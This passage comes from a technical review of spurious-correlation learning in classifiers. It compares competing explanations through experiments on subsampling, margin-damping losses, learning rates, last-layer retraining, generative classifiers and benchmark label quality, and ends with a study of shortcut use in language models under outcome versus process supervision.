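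The reply does not cover the failures that Nagarajan and colleagues found in linear classifiers, on the random features of MNIST digits and on the obesity data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, linear networks showed little bias, even with strong amplification. Those experiments used 3,200 examples in 100 dimensions with overlapping classes, so the training data were not separable. A linear model therefore had a finite optimum that doesn't depend on the scale of the features. Separable data have no finite optimum, and the scale affects both the weight norm and the speed of learning. This is why the linear classifier that Puli and colleagues trained could rely on a spurious feature ten times larger than a perfect invariant one. For linear classifiers, availability matters only when combined with a preference for small norms or with training that stops early, while nonlinear networks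 show the bias even when the classes overlap.

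## Experiments that separate the explanations

All the explanations above lead to more errors on the minority group, so those errors alone rarely identify the cause. But the explanations have different implications for what should happen when developers change the data, the loss or the model. The table shows how each change should affect reliance on the spurious feature under each explanation, apart from chance effects. The invariant feature is fully informative in every column except "missing information", where it is only partly informative.

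| Change | Missing information | Limited data | Large margins | Slow convergence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add data from the same distribution | Stays | Falls | Falls once the minority is too large to memorise cheaply | Stays | Falls if the network can no longer memorise the exceptions |
| Train longer | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls, very slowly | Falls until the network fits the exceptions |
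| Remove majority examples until the groups are equal | Disappears if the features err independently | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Give minority examples more weight | Disappears if the features err independently | Disappears | Returns once the model fits every example | Disappears | Falls until the network fits the exceptions |
| Penalise large scores | Stays | No clear prediction | Falls | Falls | Falls |
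| Shrink the spurious feature | Stays | Falls | Falls | Builds up later, to the same limit | Falls |
| Change the architecture | Stays if the model can still compute the optimum | Depends on how many examples each feature takes to learn | Falls if the model is too small to memorise | No prediction beyond linear models | Depends on how easily the model extracts each feature |

No single experiment separates all five explanations. Removing majority examples should work under every explanation, so success with balanced data is weak evidence for any one of them. Giving minority examples more weight is more informative, because two of the explanations imply that it should fail in a model large enough to fit every training example.

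### Removing majority examples and upweighting minority ones

Sagawa and colleagues compared upweighting with subsampling as ways of balancing the groups. Upweighting failed in their large models, as described earlier. Subsampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This left only 3.4% of the training data for CelebA and 4.6% for Waterbirds, about 220 bird pictures. Large models trained on these subsets still did well, and with subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error on both datasets.

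| CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, all data, minority upweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large model, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The max-margin argument explains why upweighting and subsampling have different effects. Upweighting does not change the max-margin classifier, but subsampling removes most of the majority group's margin constraints. Fitting the remaining examples with the invariant feature then no longer takes much more memorisation than fitting them with the spurious one.

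Subsampling has a drawback, as the earlier example with perpendicular noise vectors shows. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the max-margin classifier gets almost every new minority example wrong and almost every new majority example right. If developers discard 800 majority examples, the classifier stops using the background but gets 44% of each group wrong, because it fits the 200 remaining examples mostly through their noise. Puli and colleagues also warn that models overfit more easily on a subsampled dataset. On CelebA, subsampling evidently did little harm, so a few thousand portraits were enough to learn something general about hair colour.

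If the features err independently, missing information alone cannot explain why upweighting fails. Slow convergence doesn't fit well either, because upweighting should fix it. Nagarajan and colleagues' duplication experiment showed that unequal numbers can do harm without any change in geometry, but equal weights did not repair the harm here. Two explanations remain. The model may end up with the smallest weights that fit the data, or it may learn gender first because gender is easier to extract, then memorise the blond men before it learns about hair. Both end with memorised exceptions, and the subsampling experiment cannot distinguish between them.

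### Losses that discourage large margins

If large margins are the problem, a loss that stops rewarding them should help. Puli and colleagues argue for *uniform* margins, meaning the same score for the correct label on every example. Their theorem concerns the linear data described earlier, in which the invariant coordinate is the label $y$, another coordinate is the spurious feature at scale $B$, and the rest are noise. If there are more examples than input dimensions and a classifier gives every training example the same margin $b$, then its weight on the invariant coordinate is $b$ and all its other weights are zero.

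The proof is short. Equal margins mean that $w \cdot x_i = b\,y_i$ for every example, which is a system of $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. Putting a weight of $b$ on the coordinate that equals $y$ solves all of them. With more equations than unknowns and random noise, there is no other solution. (The sample also has to contain both a majority and a minority example, since otherwise the two feature coordinates are proportional. The theorem leaves this out, but the chance of such a sample is negligible.)

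The result depends on the invariant feature having the same strength in every example. In the earlier example, majority animals lay 0.5 from the boundary and minority animals lay 2 from it. Weights of 0.8 on shape and 0.6 on the background gave every animal a margin of 1. So a linear classifier can have uniform margins and still misclassify a majority animal when its background flips. More than one classifier can also have uniform margins when there are more dimensions than examples, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge.

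They propose four losses, all of which fall as the margin grows to some threshold and then rise again:

- A damped log loss multiplies the score by $1-\sigma(yh/T)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $T$ sets the scale, before computing the log loss. It is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$. (The paper gives $0.278\,T$, which is the damped score at that point and not the margin.)
- A stitched log loss is the ordinary one up to a margin of $u$, then treats any larger margin $m$ as $2u - m$.
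- A logarithmic penalty adds $\lambda\ln(1+h^2)$ to the log loss.
- A squared penalty adds $\lambda h^2$. This is the score penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues introduced against gradient starvation.

The next table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast are established methods that use a first model's behaviour to guess which examples belong to the minority. The researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data in the columns marked "groups known", and used only class labels in the others.

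| | CelebA, groups known | Waterbirds, groups known | CivilComments, groups known | CelebA, unknown | Waterbirds, unknown | CivilComments, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Damped | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
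| Stitched | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| Squared penalty | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

All the new losses beat ERM in every column, and their advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest when the groups were unknown. But each figure averages only two runs, and the ERM results on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

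The improvement is evidence that missing information isn't the whole cause, because a classifier that minimises a penalised loss still uses the background whenever it adds information. But the improvement doesn't single out the max-margin explanation, because a loss with a finite optimum also has two other effects. It converges faster, which reduces the statistical skew, and it makes the network keep adjusting after the easy examples are right, which counters gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues object that Pezeshki and colleagues' theory doesn't apply to the linear data above, where the squared penalty still works. This shows that uniform margins can explain the penalty's success there, but not that they explain it on photographs.

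### Large learning rates

In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, varying the learning rate (the size of each step in gradient descent) together with the weight decay changed ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best ERM model was trained with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 in the majority and minority groups alike. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps make training too unstable to maximise margins, so the margins stay roughly uniform.

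Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested the effect more systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). In most experiments they trained each network at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until it labelled every training example correctly, and averaged at least three runs. In their test data, the spurious feature carried no information about the label. Test accuracy rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training broke down. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates they tried.

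| Task | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 2.5% exceptions | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, 2.5% exceptions | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Dim digit beside a brighter, spurious one, 2.5% exceptions | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 picture beside a spurious digit, 10% exceptions | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Long parity with a shorter, spurious parity, 10% exceptions | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
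| CelebA, worst group | Pretrained Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The networks in each row have the same data and architecture, so the optimal classifier is also the same. Missing information or a shortage of data therefore cannot explain a difference of more than 50 points between two of them, which must arise during training.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that the network relies on the spurious feature early in training, and that large steps make its weights and scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose the score for the correct label is $+k$ on the majority and $-k$ on a minority of 2.5%. The minority accounts for about 10% of the total log loss at $k = 1$ and about 95% at $k = 5$. As the scores grow, they argue, the exceptions dominate each update, as if someone had upweighted them, and the network stops relying on the spurious feature before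 it has memorised them.

Small steps limit this pressure, because a classifier that uses only the spurious feature stops increasing its scores at $\ln 39 \approx 3.7$, where the gradients from the two groups cancel. Large steps can overshoot that point, which would explain why step size matters. In support of this mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from the exceptions at any point in training, though they don't claim to have a complete explanation.

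Their measurements don't fit the uniform-margin reading. If high learning rates equalised margins, they should also bring the average losses of the two groups closer together. Instead, the ratio of majority loss to minority loss was slightly further from 1 at a high rate on the coloured digits (0.0034, against 0.0039 at a low rate) and much further on the paired digits (0.0000074, against 0.0095). This is fair but not decisive evidence against Puli and colleagues' account outside CelebA, because the ratio doesn't correct for the size of the network's weights. Larger weights increase the differences between margins even if the margins stay in the same proportions.

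Changes to training other than tuning the learning rate also bring this benefit. On the coloured digits with a ResNet18, the best accuracy was 92.2% from tuning the learning rate, 91.8% from a loss that emphasises difficult examples, 91.2% from momentum and 89.7% from a penalty on squared weights, while the worst settings of each gave about 68% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, the loss that emphasises difficult examples reached only 40.4%, against 47.5% for the learning rate. Several changes to training evidently interfere with the same failure, so a theory that covers only one of them is incomplete.

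### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies minority examples may never have learned the invariant feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds, then removed the spurious feature from the test images by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

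| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on those images. It had learned the invariant feature, but the background outweighed it in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the network's output score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

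Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, therefore keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The retraining by Chaudhuri and colleagues described earlier works in much the same way.

Pretraining is a rival explanation, since the network may have learned bird features from ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-20 on composite images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The lower half, which determined the label, showed a harder digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the halves always matched in training, the network scored 0% on mismatched pictures. Yet logistic regression on its last-layer features classified the lower-half digits and clothing with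 high accuracy. It classified the vehicles well only if the training set contained some mismatched pictures. When 1% or 5% were mismatched, its accuracy on vehicles was almost as high as that of a network trained on the lower halves alone.

These results narrow the claim about simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues' finding still holds for the networks' predictions, but the harder feature was often present inside the network, and most of it disappeared only when the correlation was perfect and the features differed greatly in difficulty. This favours the explanations based on margins and slow convergence, because their theorems describe linear classifiers on given features, and the last layer of a network is such a classifier.

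Kirichenko and colleagues also report that retraining the last layer works significantly better on held-out data than on the original training data. Memorisation would explain this. If the features separate the minority training examples by their individual details, a new last layer fitted to the same examples can use those details again. A layer fitted to held-out examples has to use the bird instead.

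Balanced retraining can succeed even when missing information explains the reliance on spurious features, because balancing changes which classifier is optimal. It also doesn't always remove that reliance. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

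### Generative classifiers

The classifiers so far are *discriminative*, which means that they learn the probability of a label given the input. A *generative* classifier learns how probable the whole input is given each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

A generative classifier keeps learning after the background has made the label obvious, because it still has to model the rest of the image. If classifiers rely on spurious features mainly because easy examples stop producing gradients, generative training should reduce that reliance.

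Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five benchmarks. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to a picture. To classify a picture, they added several random samples of noise to it, had the model try to remove each one under every possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model with a class marker at the start of each comment. They trained all models from scratch and chose settings without using group labels. Each table cell gives accuracy on the training distribution, then accuracy on the worst group or on new surroundings.

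| | ERM | Discriminative, classes balanced | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 51.1 / 27.5 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

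The generative classifier had the best second accuracy figure on every benchmark, but the reasons seem to differ. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it was also much better on ordinary test data, and its two accuracies lay on the same trend line as those of the discriminative models. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning more from limited data rather than from any special resistance to spurious features. On CelebA, balancing the classes gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as the generative classifier. This result also weakens the evidence for uniform margins on CelebA, because Puli and colleagues used separate loss settings for each class.

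The most careful comparison used CivilComments, where Li and colleagues kept the architecture and number of parameters the same and changed only the objective. A discriminative model, which predicts the label from the text, reached 35.7% accuracy in the worst group, while a generative model, which predicts the text given the label, reached 61.4%. Better general features were not the reason for the improvement, because training the discriminative model to also predict the text without the label gave 35.4%. The discriminative model's gradients soon vanished on majority examples and decayed later on minority examples. The generative model's gradients stayed similar in both groups and rose slightly during training.

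This is what gradient starvation implies, and it is the clearest support for that explanation on realistic data. But the classifier may simply have labelled more comments toxic. That could also raise accuracy on a group of toxic comments it used to miss while lowering average accuracy, which fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

Li and colleagues also studied a linear case, where the generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA estimates each class's mean and a shared covariance matrix, which give the weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$. In their data, shape has mean $\pm1$ and standard deviation 0.15, and the background is $\pm B$ and matches the label 90% of the time. With 1,024 additional noise coordinates, logistic regression put substantial weight on the background until it had thousands of examples, whereas LDA put almost none on it after 16 examples.

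With unlimited data, the LDA weight on each feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. The background has mean $0.8B$ and variance $0.36B^2$, so it contributes $0.8/0.36 \approx 2.2$ to the score for any $B$. Shape typically contributes $1/0.15^2 \approx 44$. Unlike a max-margin classifier, LDA is therefore unaffected by rescaling the background.

The advantage reverses when shape is less reliable. At a standard deviation of 0.6, shape contributes only 2.8, and LDA misclassifies 37% of the minority even with unlimited data. The Bayes-optimal classifier misclassifies 16%. LDA does worse because it treats the two-valued background as Gaussian. Li and colleagues also found that LDA did worse than logistic regression on both measures at this setting. Generative training helps when the invariant feature is the most consistent one, but not when that feature is only partly informative.

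The from-scratch results also show how much pretraining matters. ERM trained from scratch reached 32.2% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 73.8% for Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network. The two studies differ in other ways, but the large gap fits Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining reduces the data needed to learn the invariant feature.

### Whether Waterbirds and CelebA are fully predictive

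Much of this reasoning assumes that the bird or the hair determines the label. Puli and colleagues state this for both datasets without testing it, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Label errors matter more in Waterbirds than they first seem to. In the training set, 3,498 of the 3,682 pictures labelled "landbird" have a land background, and 1,057 of the 1,113 labelled "waterbird" have a water background. Both shares are 95%, so the background evidently follows the recorded label. If a recorded label is wrong, the background usually matches the wrong label, and the bird's shape is then only partly informative about the recorded label.

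The effect depends on how common the label errors are. Suppose 1% of birds that look like waterbirds have the wrong label. When one of these birds appears on land, the probability that its recorded label is "waterbird" drops from 99% to 84%. The most accurate classifier still predicts "waterbird", and would switch to "landbird" only if the error rate exceeded 5%. A few wrong labels would therefore affect a classifier's confidence more than its accuracy.

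Occlusion and low resolution could do more damage. Shrinking a picture removes detail from a bird that is small, turned away or partly hidden, while water still looks like water. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested on grey backgrounds still got 4.5% of the worse class wrong, which gives a rough measure of the damage. Suppose this error were unavoidable, shape behaved like the Gaussian feature used earlier, and its errors were independent of a background that matches the class in 95% of images. The most accurate classifier would then be right on 99.5% of the majority but only 80% of the minority.

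The pretrained ERM network in the same study scored 73.8%, so an error of 4.5% on birds alone could account for most of the failure on Waterbirds. But that error may be avoidable. The network learned from fewer than 5,000 pictures, three quarters of them landbirds, and some of its errors surely reflect that. Testing people on the same pictures, at the same resolution and without backgrounds, would help to settle how much information is missing.

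CelebA is harder to judge. "Blond" has no sharp boundary, and hats, lighting and cropping can hide the hair or change its apparent colour. If annotators applied the word differently to men and women, gender would help predict the label even when the hair is fully visible. After balanced training, Sagawa and colleagues' large model still had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, which could reflect ambiguous labels or the small subsample. They also note that groups in real datasets can differ in other ways, such as how noisy their labels are.

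Neither benchmark is therefore a clean example of the fully predictive case. Experiments on coloured and composite digits give firmer support to theories of that case, because the experimenters control how the features relate to the label. Results on the photographs probably reflect both missing information and failures of training, in proportions that nobody has measured.

### A test on language models

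Most of these experiments use networks that are small by current standards. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts in three pretrained language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared *outcome supervision*, which rewards a correct final answer, with *process supervision*, which also checks each step. They tested the models on 472 mathematics problems, each in its standard form and in a version that explicitly changed a rule, for example by putting addition before multiplication. The shortcut was to apply the familiar rule anyway. They averaged the results over five runs.

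| | Outcome, standard rules | Outcome, altered rules | Process, standard rules | Process, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process supervision hardly changed accuracy on the standard problems but raised it by 15 to 30 points on the altered ones. Chen and colleagues also observe that, under outcome supervision, the larger Qwen model had a wider accuracy gap between standard and altered problems. But it was more accurate on both kinds, so the wider gap doesn't mean it was worse at applying altered rules.

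They then trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect which symbol the text contained and which operation the altered rule assigned to it. In the outcome-supervised models, the classifiers detected the symbol easily from the first layer, but their accuracy on the operation stayed near chance in every layer. In the process-supervised models, accuracy on the operation improved in the deeper layers. The outcome-supervised result differs from last-layer retraining, where the neglected feature was usually recoverable, and suggests that large models don't fail only by underusing recoverable features. Each of these measurements comes from a single run.

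The experiment is only loosely related to the theories in the earlier sections. Chen and colleagues assume that the correct reasoning gives no further information about the training reward once the shortcut is known, whereas in the classifier theories for fully informative features, it is the shortcut that adds nothing once the invariant feature is known. The familiar rule also came from pretraining rather than from a spurious correlation that the researchers controlled, and they did not vary the share of exceptions, the margins or the scale of a feature. The results fit the idea that a richer training signal reduces reliance on shortcuts, as with generative classifiers. A closer test would fine-tune a language model on data with a known share of exceptions and compare subsampling with upweighting.
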